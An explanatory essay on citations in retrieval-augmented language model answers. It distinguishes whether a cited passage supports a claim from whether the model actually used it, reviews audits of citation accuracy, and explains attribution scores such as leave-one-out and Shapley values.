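# Are Retrieved Citations an Adequate Explanation of a Language Model's Answer?

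## How citations get into a language model's answer

A citation in a language model's answer is a marker that ties a statement to a passage of text or a web page. Search engines, chatbots and the assistants that companies build over their own documents now routinely include citations. Readers can use a citation to check the statement, and they can also take it as an explanation of why the model gave that answer. Whether it can serve as an explanation depends first on how it got into the answer.

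### Tokens, memory and retrieval

A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Suppose the text so far is the question "When did the Sydney Harbour Bridge open?" followed by the words "It opened in". A good model will give "1932" a probability close to 1 and spread the remainder over other years and words.

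A language model can answer a question with nothing but the question in its input. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts its training text well. Facts that the text repeats often enough end up stored in these parameters, which serve as the model's parametric memory. This memory keeps no record of sources, so a model that answers "1932" from it has no list of the documents it learned the year from. The memory is also limited to what was in the training data, and where it has little on a subject, the model can produce a fluent but false answer.

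Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is the usual remedy. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) describes it as retrieving relevant documents and then using them to generate the answer. The system adds the retrieved passages to the model's input along with the question, and the model's parameters don't change. So the passages can affect the answer only by adding to the text from which the model computes its probabilities. For the bridge, P("1932" | question) becomes P("1932" | question, passages), where the bar means "given". The new probability may differ a lot from the old one or hardly at all.

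### One question, step by step

Suppose someone asks the bridge question to an assistant with a search tool. According to Google's documentation, a Gemini model first determines whether a search could improve the answer and, if so, writes one or more queries. Google's search engine similarly uses a model to write its AI answers, and that model sends out several related queries at once, which Google's guide for website owners calls query fan-out. Here the queries might be "Sydney Harbour Bridge opening date" and "Sydney Harbour Bridge construction history".

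The queries return more text than the model needs, so the system ranks it. In a tutorial from Cohere, a company that sells language models to businesses, one component retrieves candidate documents and another reranks them before the model writes its answer. Some systems also filter the results. Recent versions of Anthropic's *Web search tool* let the company's model, Claude, write and run code to do this before the results reach its input.

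In an invented example, three short passages survive. Passage A gives March 1932 as the date the bridge opened to traffic. Passage B, from a different site, also gives 1932. Passage C gives 1930, perhaps because its author confused the opening with the year the two halves of the arch met. The model already has 1932 in parametric memory.

Software now assembles the prompt, the whole text that the model receives. OpenAI's guide to citation formatting recommends giving each passage a stable ID and clearly formatted text, with optional details such as a title or web address. The developer also chooses how much text one citation covers. OpenAI suggests a block, such as a paragraph of a contract, as the best default, because whole documents are imprecise and line ranges are harder for the model to get right. Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature that uses smaller units, splitting supplied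 plain text and PDF files into sentences. Developers can also attach a title and some background to a document. The model receives both but cannot cite either.

The model then writes "It opened in 1932", followed by the marker. In OpenAI's recommended format, the marker consists of a special opening character, the word "cite", a separator, the passage's ID and a closing character. OpenAI advises developers to keep these characters because they closely match the ones its models are trained on. Ordinary software then finds the markers, looks up their IDs and turns the markers into links. Anthropic's feature works similarly. Claude outputs citations in a standard format, and software converts them into the quoted text and its location.

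The reader sees 1932 and a link to A, but nothing on the screen shows that B and C were also in the input. Developers can get this information. OpenAI's web search guide describes a field that lists every web address the model consulted, often more than the answer cites.

### Where the marker comes from

In this walk-through, the model wrote the marker itself, along with the answer. Other systems create their markers differently, and the method limits what a marker can show about how the model produced the answer.

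One method is to write the answer first and then search for something to cite. *MedCite* (2025), a study of citations in medical answers, calls this post-generation citation. Suppose the model writes that a bridge opened in 1932, and a search step then finds a page with the same date and cites it. That page was not in the input when the model wrote "1932", so it cannot have raised the probability of that token. (The model may have seen the page in training, but the search step cannot detect that.) Wallat and colleagues describe a variant that is easier to misread, in which the model receives retrieved passages before it writes, but the citations come from a separate, later search that doesn't use those passages. They call both versions unfaithful by design, meaning that the citation does not reflect how the model arrived at the answer.

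*AI features and your website*, a guide that Google has since replaced, describes something close to this in Google's search engine. While a response is being generated, Google's models identify more supporting web pages, which lets Google show a wider set of links with the response. The guide does not specify whether text from those additional pages reaches the model that writes the response. If it does not, those links are like the page found afterwards in the bridge example.

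A system can also match a finished answer against passages it already has. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* documents a commercial service that does this. A developer submits a text and up to 200 reference passages. The service treats each sentence as one claim, returns the passages that support it, and gives the whole text a support score from 0 to 1. The text can come from anywhere, and Google gives a human-written blurb as one example. If a person typed "The bridge opened in 1932" from memory, the service could return passage A as the citation, just as it could for a model's sentence. The citation therefore doesn't show how the person or model came to write the sentence.

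According to Cohere's *RAG Citations*, the model in the default "accurate" mode also completes its whole answer before providing citations that map to segments of it, though it has the passages in its input while it writes. Cohere's reason for this order is that the citations line up more precisely with the final text. Passage A may well have shaped the answer, but the citation step, as Cohere describes it, links segments of text to sources and does not measure which passages influenced the answer.

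Matching afterwards can use more than the text. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes methods that trace an answer back to its sources through the model's internal signals. These can be hidden states (the intermediate numbers a model computes for each token) or attention patterns (how strongly the model weighted each earlier token). Because these signals come from the model's own processing of the passages, a marker based on them could in principle carry information about how the answer came about. It would still take an experiment to show that a passage with a strong signal actually influenced the answer. The documentation from the four companies does not describe a citation feature built this way.

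Most of the commercial documentation describes, or seems to describe, citation markers that the model writes along with the answer. OpenAI's format and Anthropic's feature work this way, as does Cohere's "fast" mode, which places citations inline as the answer appears. Google's Gemini documentation states that the model handles searching, processing and citing, and it shows how each citation attaches to a part of the answer. It is harder to classify because it does not explain how the system decides which source goes with which part.

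Citations written this way look like the best candidates for a report from inside the process, because one model, in one pass, produces both the claim and the marker. The trouble is that the marker is just another prediction. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, describe the choice of citation as local: it rests on the text written so far and on the retrieved evidence. For the bridge there are two steps to keep apart:

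- The model computes P("1932" | question, A, B, C) and writes "1932".
- It then computes P(marker for A | question, A, B, C, "It opened in 1932") and writes the marker.

By the second step, the model has already written "1932". Passage A contains that date, which is enough to make a marker for A likely, whether or not A helped make "1932" likely in the first step. Wallat and colleagues take the same view of citations that a prompt elicits together with the answer. They say these citations may reflect the model's process, but there is no guarantee that they do. Anthropic makes the narrower promise that its feature will cite only documents and locations the developer supplied. This rules out invented references but leaves open whether the model used the real ones.

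In the remaining method, which Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) call attribution-first in *Citation Failure in LLMs*, the model selects its pieces of evidence first and then writes the answer from them. This enforces a strict mapping between the two. For the bridge, the model would pick the sentence in A and write from it. If the writing step receives only the selected text, C can no longer affect the wording at that stage, and the citation correctly identifies what the writing step had to work with. No other design here builds in as close a link between marker and answer. Even so, a model with 1932 in parametric memory might write 1932 whatever it had selected. The method is also slow because it needs several calls to the model per answer, and none of the four companies' guides describes a product that works this way.

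Adding citations after the answer is written makes good commercial sense. Saxena and colleagues compared four methods that cite during writing with four that cite afterwards, nearly all running on the same small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Two annotators from a university library checked 100 outputs for each method and dataset. Every claim was backed by its cited source in 78% of outputs when citations were added afterwards, compared with 69% when they were written during generation. On FEVER, a collection of factual claims to verify, citing during writing scored higher for correctness, at 94% compared with 75%, but it found only 27% of the citations it should have found, while citing afterwards found 74%. Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations afterwards as the first choice in high-stakes work. A hospital or law firm that followed this advice might well get better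 references, but the process that produced them would start only after the answer was finished.

### Two readings of the same marker

The model could have produced the bridge answer in two ways. It could have taken the year from passage A, or it could have produced "1932" from parametric memory and added a marker for A because A contained the same year. In both cases the reader sees "It opened in 1932" and a link to A, and A does contain that year. Wallat and colleagues make the same point with a model that names Berlin as the capital of Germany, a fact that is both in its memory and in a retrieved document.

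Citation markers can only name passages, so the format has no way to mark a claim as remembered. OpenAI's sample instructions for passages placed directly in the prompt even forbid the model to cite outside knowledge. This is a sensible rule against invented references, but a model answering from memory can then leave the claim uncited or cite a passage that happens to agree.

To find out more, a tester has to remove or change one part of the input and ask the same question again, which is called a counterfactual run. For example, the tester could delete A and check whether the answer is still 1932. The tester can also compare the answer's probability before and after the change. Suppose "1932" has a probability of 0.98 with all three passages and 0.97 without A (both figures are invented). Removing A then made almost no difference, but this could be because B gives the same year.

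Buchmann and Gurevych distinguish corroborative attribution, which finds evidence that supports a statement, from contributive attribution, which estimates how much parts of the input affected the output, often by removing those parts and measuring how the output's probability changes. They hold that citations serve the corroborative purpose, and their benchmark task requires the model to cite the relevant document even when it already has the information in parametric memory. By that standard, the bridge answer that came from memory and cites A is a success.

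Companies sometimes describe citations as support for an answer and sometimes as a record of the sources the model used. Anthropic's *Citations* presents them as a way to verify answers, and Google's guide for website owners describes links to pages that support the information in a response. But according to Anthropic's *Search results*, a companion page about passages supplied by a developer's own search, Claude includes citations "when using information from them". OpenAI's web search guide describes a citation's position as the place in the response "where those sources were used", and Cohere writes that in fast mode a citation appears at the exact moment the model uses a piece of external context. OpenAI's formatting guide includes one sample instruction to cite any results the model uses and another to cite only sources that directly support the text.

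A reader can take the link to A in two ways. It can mean "check it here", which is a claim about A and is true if A gives 1932 as the year the bridge opened. It can also mean "this is why I said it", which is a claim about the model and is true only if A played a part in producing the answer. The reader can check the first claim in a few seconds by opening A, but doing so gives no evidence about the second.

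## Whether the cited source supports the claim

A reader who opens passage A to look for "1932" is checking support, or whether the cited passage, read on its own, backs the claim. Many papers call this citation correctness. Most of what researchers know about citation quality is about support, because they can define it precisely and score it without access to the model that wrote the answer.

### The "according to" test

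*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) proposed the definition that later work builds on, "attributable to identified sources" (AIS). A sentence s is attributable to a set of passages P if a typical listener would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to P, s".

In the paper's main example, the passage gives George Harrison's date of birth (25 February 1943) and the month his first solo album came out (November 1968). The sentence being checked says that Harrison was 25 when the album came out. It passes because a listener can work out his age from the two dates, even though the passage never states it.

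The sentence also has to be clear enough to test. "He was 25 years old" can't be tested until the earlier conversation shows who "he" is and what time the sentence refers to. Rashkin and colleagues therefore split the human rating into two steps. Raters first see the sentence and any earlier conversation, without the source, and decide whether they understand all of the sentence. Then they see the source and decide whether it supports everything in the sentence. Showing the source too early makes raters lenient, because they can use it to fill gaps in a vague sentence. In the second step, a sentence fails if even one detail is slightly changed or one piece of context is missing.

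The definition does not require the source to be right. In the bridge example, passage C gives the wrong opening year, 1930. An answer that gives 1930 and cites C is still fully supported, because "According to C, the bridge opened in 1930" is a correct statement. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the quality of sources to separate measures.

### Scoring a whole answer

An answer usually has several sentences, and some of them cite more than one passage. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) defined two scores for how well citations support such answers, as part of a benchmark called ALCE.

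- **Citation recall** is a score for sentences. A sentence gets 1 if it has at least one citation and its cited passages, joined together, support it. Otherwise it gets 0. The answer's recall is the average over its sentences.
- **Citation precision** is a score for citations. A citation gets 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not "irrelevant". It is irrelevant if the passage does not support the sentence by itself and the sentence's other citations support it without that passage. The answer's precision is the average over its citations.

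Suppose an assistant writes three sentences about the bridge, with four citations. Passages A and B come from the earlier example, D and E are new, and all four are invented.

| Sentence | Cited | What the passages contain | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened to traffic in March 1932. | A | The month and year of opening | 1 | A: 1 |
| It is a steel arch that carries trains and cars. | D, E | D describes a steel arch with rail and road lanes; E describes the harbour ferries | 1 | D: 1, E: 0 |
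| It took about eight years to build. | B | Only the year of opening | 0 | B: 0 |

Recall is (1 + 1 + 0) / 3, or 67%. Precision is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4, or 50%. Passage E scores 0 for precision because it doesn't support the second sentence, which D supports by itself. B scores 0 because the sentence that cites it scored 0 for recall.

Now suppose D mentioned only the steel arch and E only the trains and cars. Each would score 1, since the sentence needs both. But if the assistant also cited a passage F that repeats the point about the steel arch, F would count as irrelevant, even though it supports half the sentence. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this flaw but kept the rule because they knew of no model that could reliably recognise partial support.

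An answer can score high on both citation recall and precision and still be poor. Gao and colleagues tried copying the first two sentences of the top retrieved passage and citing that passage. This scored 98.7% on both measures but contained less than half as many of the expected facts as ChatGPT's normal answers. An answer can also be accurate but poorly supported by its citations. When ChatGPT answered without any passages, it was nearly as accurate as it was with five, but a search for citations afterwards found support for only 27% of its sentences, compared with 74% when it had the passages while writing.

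### Automating the check

Human rating is slow and expensive, so ALCE uses TRUE, an entailment model that predicts whether one text follows from another. TRUE has 11 billion parameters and was trained on labeled text pairs. It takes the cited passages as the premise and the sentence that cites them as the hypothesis, and outputs 1 if the sentence follows and 0 if it does not. For the third bridge sentence, the premise contains an opening year and the hypothesis is about how long construction took, so TRUE should output 0.

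Gao and colleagues compared these verdicts with those of human raters. The verdicts matched on 85% of the recall judgements and 78% of the precision judgements. That is good enough to rank systems but leaves many individual errors.

The scores become less reliable when a system selects for them. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the best automatic recall. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, automatic recall rose by 8.6 percentage points, but human-judged recall rose by only 4.6. *VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses an entailment model to delete sentences that fail its check before the reader sees them. This may well help readers, but anyone evaluating the system should use a different checker.

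Recent audits mostly use a general-purpose language model with written instructions instead, usually called an LLM judge. It can give finer labels, such as "contradicted" or "not addressed", but its mistakes affect the published rates.

### How often support fails

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, used human raters to check four early systems. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The share of fully supported sentences ranged from 11% for YouChat to 69% for Perplexity.

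Those numbers are for search engines in early 2023. Two years later, some products still had trouble finding the right page. Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight AI search tools for *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, March 2025). They gave each tool excerpts from 200 news articles by 20 publishers and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages.

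This test measures whether a tool can find a source from a quotation, which few people ask a chatbot to do, and the researchers ran each query once. It doesn't measure whether cited sources support a tool's claims, so a tool could fail it badly and still cite suitable pages. Dead links also seem to be a smaller problem now, at least for leading models. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 94% of those models' links worked.

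*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent audit of whether cited pages support the claims attached to them. It tested ten models from five companies, all with web search, on 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. An LLM judge then compared each citing sentence with a downloaded copy of the cited page and rated, on a five-level scale, how faithfully the sentence reflected it. Of 761,495 citations, 30.6% got one of the two lowest ratings. The rate was 12.3% for Claude Haiku, 42.3% for GPT-5 and 44.9% for the worst model.

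On 200 sample citations, the judge agreed well with human raters. The downloads are a bigger worry. Seo and colleagues could retrieve pages for only 63% of the citations, and they argue that the true failure rate is higher than measured because the missing pages are disproportionately from forums. The audit could also have overstated the failure rate. Most citations were either fully supported or not supported at all, and a download that misses part of a page would make a good citation look completely unsupported.

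When an answer has many citations, even a low failure rate per citation makes at least one failure likely. Claude Sonnet failed on 13.1% of its citations, but because it gave about 13 per answer, 63% of its answers contained at least one failure.

The same arithmetic helps with two seemingly conflicting studies of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) entered 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and split the overviews into 98,020 small claims. The cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims. They contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% and did not address the other 7.0%, at least in the text that Xu and colleagues could retrieve. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that Oumi, an AI start-up that ran 4,326 searches for the New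 York Times, could not verify 56% of the correct answers through their links.

Oumi, however, counted whole answers. According to the Miami Herald, it called an answer "ungrounded" if the links did not completely support the information, so a single unsupported detail could be enough. If each claim had an 11% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, an answer with seven claims would contain at least one unsupported claim 56% of the time (1 − 0.89⁷ ≈ 0.56). The match with Oumi's rate is partly luck, since the studies used different questions and judges, but both rates could be about right.

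Oumi found that the share of correct answers rose from 85% with Gemini 2 to 91% with Gemini 3, but the share of those correct answers that the links did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%. Google replied that the study has "serious holes". If the trend is real, the answers became harder to check as they became more accurate.

A model that cites better sources does not necessarily represent them more accurately. In Seo and colleagues' audit, only 8.0% of GPT-5's citations were to an unsuitable type of source, but it often misrepresented what it cited. Claude Haiku had the lowest rate of misrepresentation, though 30.1% of its citations were to unsuitable sources. For one question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, so the answers alone did not reveal how much their citations differed. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health,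 and every citation passed. Google's and Perplexity's models cited marketing blogs, and at least 80% of their citations failed.

### Long research reports

Deep research products run many searches and write a long report with dozens of citations. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Salesforce, tested nine search and deep research products on 303 questions in August 2025. An LLM judge compared every statement with every source the product listed, to check whether each citation was accurate and whether any other listed source would have supported the statement.

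GPT-5's deep research mode did best, with 79.1% of its citations accurate, compared with 31.4% for GPT-5's ordinary web search. Citation accuracy alone is not enough to judge a product, as Perplexity's deep research mode shows. 58% of its citations were accurate, but it gave only about one citation for every five statements, and 97.5% of the statements relevant to the question had no support in any source it listed. The judge's verdicts had a correlation of only 0.62 with human ones, so small differences between products mean little. Judge error is less likely to explain a gap as large as the one between 79.1% and 31.4%.

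Onweller and colleagues, at the consulting firm PwC, tested 14 models on 130 research questions in a deep research system they built. They checked whether each cited link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the specific facts in the claim. For the leading models, more than 80% of the pages were on topic, but only 39% to 77% of the claims were supported by the cited page. A reader who only skimmed the page to check its topic would therefore often miss that it didn't support the claim.

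They also varied how many times a model could use its search tools. With 2 uses, about 80% of claims passed for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. With 150 uses, this fell to 17% for GPT-5.4 and 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the links kept working and the pages stayed on topic. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many passages. (Where several agents share the work, the mistake may enter before the final writing step, and *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) tries to trace it to the responsible agent.)

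Part of the failure rate could come from the scoring. Onweller and colleagues applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, though it may not have belonged to all of them. They also counted uncertain cases as failures. Neither rule changed with the number of searches, so the fall from 79% to 17% is probably real, unless more searching also led to longer stretches of uncited text.

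### A real passage about something else

Some citation errors are easy to miss because the passage contains the same words or number as the answer but is about something else. Suppose a doctor asks a hospital's assistant for the starting dose of a drug. The search step returns a passage from a different drug's leaflet that reads "The recommended starting dose is 5 mg once daily". The passage doesn't name the drug because the name was in a heading that the system cut off when it split the leaflet into passages. The assistant answers "5 mg once daily" and cites the passage with a working link.

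This citation should not pass the AIS standard because the passage doesn't identify the drug in the claim. In practice, Rashkin and colleagues told raters to flag sources that were too short or contained unclear references, and they left flagged cases out of the scores. An entailment model that outputs only 1 or 0 can't flag such cases. ALCE reduces the risk by putting the page title in front of each passage, which would help here if the title names the drug. It would not help if one leaflet gave different doses for adults and children and the passage was missing the heading that identifies the age group.

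*Beyond fabrication* (2026) studies a similar problem, in which AI research agents writing papers attach a real number from an experiment to the wrong quantity. The agents' logs hold thousands of results, and the same value often appears for several quantities. This makes it hard to establish which result a sentence refers to, even though finding a matching number is easy.

A scientific citation can point to a real paper that doesn't show what the answer claims. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,649 citations that three models made to real biomedical papers and trials. One LLM judge found that 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it and 15.9% did not support it at all. A second judge put that last group at 10.6%. Answers that were otherwise well grounded were not detectably more or less likely to contain a citation that did not support the claim at all, so a careful-looking answer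 gives little assurance that its citations support its claims.

Models can also overstate how close a paper is to the question. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) gave six systems a set of papers and asked them whether anyone had already studied a given research question. The systems claimed 38 times that a paper was a near match, and independent checks rejected 26 of those claims. When the systems checked their own claims, they rejected 21 of the 26 wrong ones and kept 9 of the 12 correct ones. A model can therefore catch at least some of these errors on a second look, but it may also reject a few good citations.

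### What support leaves open

A reader can check a supported claim by reading one passage, without first finding a source. This is valuable even if the model produced the year from parametric memory, because the passage is still evidence about the bridge.

For the same reason, support alone does not show how the model produced the answer. The test compares a passage with a sentence, without examining the model, the prompt or the run that produced the sentence. It therefore gives "1932" the same score whether the model copied it from the passage or remembered it. Similarly, Gao and colleagues raised the recall of the answers that readers would see by selecting among four answers, which did not change how ChatGPT had written any of them. A better entailment model would not fix this, and Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) found in *Cited but Unused* that entailment checks did no better than chance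 at detecting answers from memory.

A failed check is also weak evidence about how the model produced its answer. A citation is faithful only if the passage supports the claim and the model used the passage, so a citation that fails the check is not faithful. The model may still have used the passage, though. If it takes a date from passage A but miscopies "March 1932" as "May 1932", A does not support the claim, even though the model got the year from A.

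## What it means for an answer to depend on a source

To find out whether a source produced a claim, a tester needs to define what that means and then measure it. Both are difficult, mainly because a model can often reach the same answer in more than one way.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its prediction. An explanation can be either without being the other. The paper gives the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may act on a reason that had nothing to do with the prediction.

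They also propose rules for testing faithfulness, two of which apply to citations. Human ratings of an explanation are not evidence that it is faithful, because the raters don't know how the model works. An answer key of "correct" explanations isn't evidence either, because it records what the model should have relied on. By these rules, a support score measures something closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, whether a person or an entailment model produces it.

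A useful explanation isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights would go with correct answers, even though the highlights would have no connection to the model's reasoning.

They are equally wary of methods described as interpretable by design, and treat that description as a claim to test. The same caution applies to citations that a model writes along with its answer.

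Jacovi and Goldberg did not expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful, since an explanation simplifies and therefore loses information. They asked researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness. Researchers still haven't agreed on how to do this. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem because researchers can't directly observe how a model decides, so they rely on substitute measures, which are based on different assumptions and can give conflicting results.

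### Two kinds of attribution

The terms "corroborative" and "contributive" attribution come from *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023). A corroborative test checks only whether the source supports the sentence, so its result would be the same if a different model had written the sentence. A contributive test compares what a particular model did with what it would have done without the source.

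Their definition of contributive attribution covers only training documents, so they compare the model with one trained without the document. They suggest checking whether the answer's content changes. Suppose a model gives the moon's diameter as "3,475 kilometers". A document contributed if a model trained without it would have answered "At least 3,000 kilometers", but not if that model would have answered "3,475,000 meters", which is the same claim in different units.

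Retraining a large model for every document is impractical, but deleting a passage from a prompt takes only one more run. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies the contributive idea to text in the prompt and names this task context attribution. One motivation is to help catch misread sources, as when a model turns "March 1932" into "May 1932". A corroborative search may find no support for the wrong date, but a contributive method should point to passage A, where a person can spot the mistake.

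### When a citation is faithful

Wallat and colleagues combine both kinds of attribution in one definition. A citation is faithful if it meets three conditions:

1. The cited document is one of those the model received as context.
2. The document supports the claim.
3. The document had a causal impact on the claim.

The claim here is the whole proposition that the marked words belong to. If only the token "1932" is marked, the claim is that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932.

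The first condition excludes a page that a search step found after the model had finished, and the second is the support test. The third is new, and its term "causal impact" can mean either dependence or use. The answer depends on a source if removing or altering the source would change the answer. The model used a source if information from it passed into the answer in the actual run.

The distinction between using a source and depending on it also applies to people. Suppose someone looks up the year in a newspaper while an encyclopedia with the same year sits on the shelf. They used the newspaper, but their answer doesn't depend on it, because without it they would have found the same year in the encyclopedia. An answer can also depend on a source without making much use of it. For example, a retrieved page containing the instruction "answer in French" would change the answer without supplying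 any of its facts.

Wallat and colleagues write that information should flow from the document to the claim, which seems to require that the model use the document. They admit that this definition is abstract and offer two more concrete conditions that any faithful citation should meet.

Under the first condition, if a tester changes "1932" in passage A to "1950", the model should either give a different answer or reach the same answer differently, for example from other evidence or from memory. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't prove the citation unfaithful, because the model could have used passage A in the original run and passage B after the edit. Checking this would require following the model's internal process. Wallat and colleagues left the condition untested because they considered current techniques insufficient.

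The other condition is that adding irrelevant documents should not change the citations as long as the answer stays the same. Testing this requires only the model's inputs and outputs, and they built their experiment on this condition. A violation is informative, but a pass is only weak evidence that the answer depends on the cited source. For example, a model that answers from memory and then cites the first passage containing "1932" would pass whenever the added documents don't mention that year.

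They also propose changing the format so that a model answering from memory leaves out the citation or names "model memory" as the source.

### Working the numbers

The bridge example shows how much dependence and use can differ. Suppose the model receives at most two passages, and we know the probability of the correct answer with both, with each alone, and with neither. We can compute two common scores from these four probabilities.

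The leave-one-out score of A is the probability with both passages minus the probability without A. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. For passages, start with none and add them one at a time, recording how much each raises the probability when it joins. Do this in every possible order and average the results. With two passages there are only two orders, so

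Shapley value of A = ½ × [P(A alone) − P(neither)] + ½ × [P(both) − P(other passage alone)]

All the figures below are invented.

| Case | Neither | A alone | Other alone | Both | Leave-one-out, A | Shapley, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A gives the year, no memory | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B both give the year, no memory | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A and B both give the year, memory right 90% of the time | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
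| A and B both give the year, memory always right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The answer needs both passages, no memory | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only A gives the year, memory right 60% of the time | 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

In the top row, the model can't answer without A and always answers when it has A, so the year almost certainly came from A.

Now suppose B also gives the year. Deleting either passage alone changes nothing, because the other still gives the year. Both leave-one-out scores are therefore 0, yet deleting both passages takes the probability from 1 to 0. This is overdetermination, in which either of two causes would have been enough. It is likely to be common in practice, since *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) notes that the content needed for a correct answer may appear in several retrieved documents.

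The Shapley value handles this better. Whichever passage comes first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each gets 1/2 and together they receive full credit for the answer. The values always add up to the answer's probability with all the passages minus its probability with none. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026) uses this property to divide credit among search components.

But 1/2 doesn't mean that half the answer came from A, or that the model used A half the time. Three models could produce exactly the same four probabilities in different ways. One always copies the year from A and uses B only if A is missing, another does the reverse, and the third blends both. They get the same leave-one-out scores and the same Shapley values, and no formula that uses only these probabilities could tell them apart. The probabilities describe how likely a model is to give the answer with each set of passages,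 but these models differ in how they use the passages when both are present.

The scores are even easier to misread when the model can also answer from memory. If it is right 90% of the time without any passages, only 0.1 of probability is left to divide, and A and B get 0.05 each. Despite A's low score, the model could be copying the year from A whenever A is present, with memory as an unused backup, or it could be answering from memory whenever it can. If memory is always right, both scores fall to 0 and still don't distinguish these possibilities.

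Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect no sources to be attributed when a model answers from memory. That seems right, but we can't safely infer from a lack of attributed sources that the model answered from memory. A low score for A means that the model could have given the same answer without A, but it may still have used A. Abbas and colleagues similarly distinguish what a model knew from what it used.

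If the question is instead "How long did the bridge take to build?", the model needs both passages to work out the answer, eight years. Passage A gives 1932 as the opening year, and the other passage gives 1924 as the year work began. The leave-one-out scores are now 1 each, which adds up to more than the total effect of the passages. The Shapley values are 1/2 each, the same as when A and B were interchangeable.

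So a Shapley value alone can't separate a passage that the answer couldn't do without from one that made no difference to the outcome. A further number can:

P(both) − P(A alone) − P(other alone) + P(neither)

This is +1 when the answer needs both passages and −1 when either is enough. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* has a related measure that places pairs of search components on a scale from redundancy to synergy.

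Here, dependence is good evidence of use. The model has not memorized either date, and each appears only once in the passages, so both dates probably reached the answer through the passages. A high leave-one-out score is therefore much more informative about use than a low one.

In the last row, A only makes the model more confident. If the system always writes the most likely token, it writes "1932" with or without A, so the text doesn't depend on A. If it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, deleting A would produce a different year in about four runs out of ten. Whether the answer "would change" therefore depends on whether the tester compares the text or the probabilities.

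Faizan and Alharthi (2026) prove in *ProvenAI* that when a model is confident and always picks the most likely token, any change in its text implies a real shift in the token probabilities. The reverse doesn't hold, because the probabilities can shift without changing which token is most likely. Faizan and Alharthi conclude that a low score based on text alone cannot prove that a passage had no effect.

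### Deleting one passage at a time

Real prompts may contain dozens of passages or hundreds of sentences, and testers don't know the probabilities in advance. The simplest context attribution method is leave-one-out, usually on a logarithmic scale. The tester doesn't ask for a new answer, but has the model compute the probability of the original one:

score of A = log P(answer | question, all passages) − log P(answer | question, all passages except A)

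In the last row of the table, this gives log(0.99 / 0.6), or about 0.50. For the earlier bridge figures of 0.98 with A and 0.97 without it, the score is about 0.01. A negative score means the passage made the answer less likely, as passage C might because it gives the wrong year.

Scoring every passage takes one run for each of them plus one for the full prompt. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, combine several ways to make this cheaper:

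- A language model processes text from left to right, so deleting a passage doesn't affect the computation for anything before it. Storing and reusing those results saves about half the work without changing the scores.
- The tester can delete whole paragraphs first and then test single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered most. In their data, a paragraph's score had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores.
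- A smaller model from the same family can compute the scores for an answer that the large model wrote. They used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters in place of one with 70 billion.

Together these can make leave-one-out more than 300 times faster. Attributing an answer then takes about a thirtieth of the time needed to write it.

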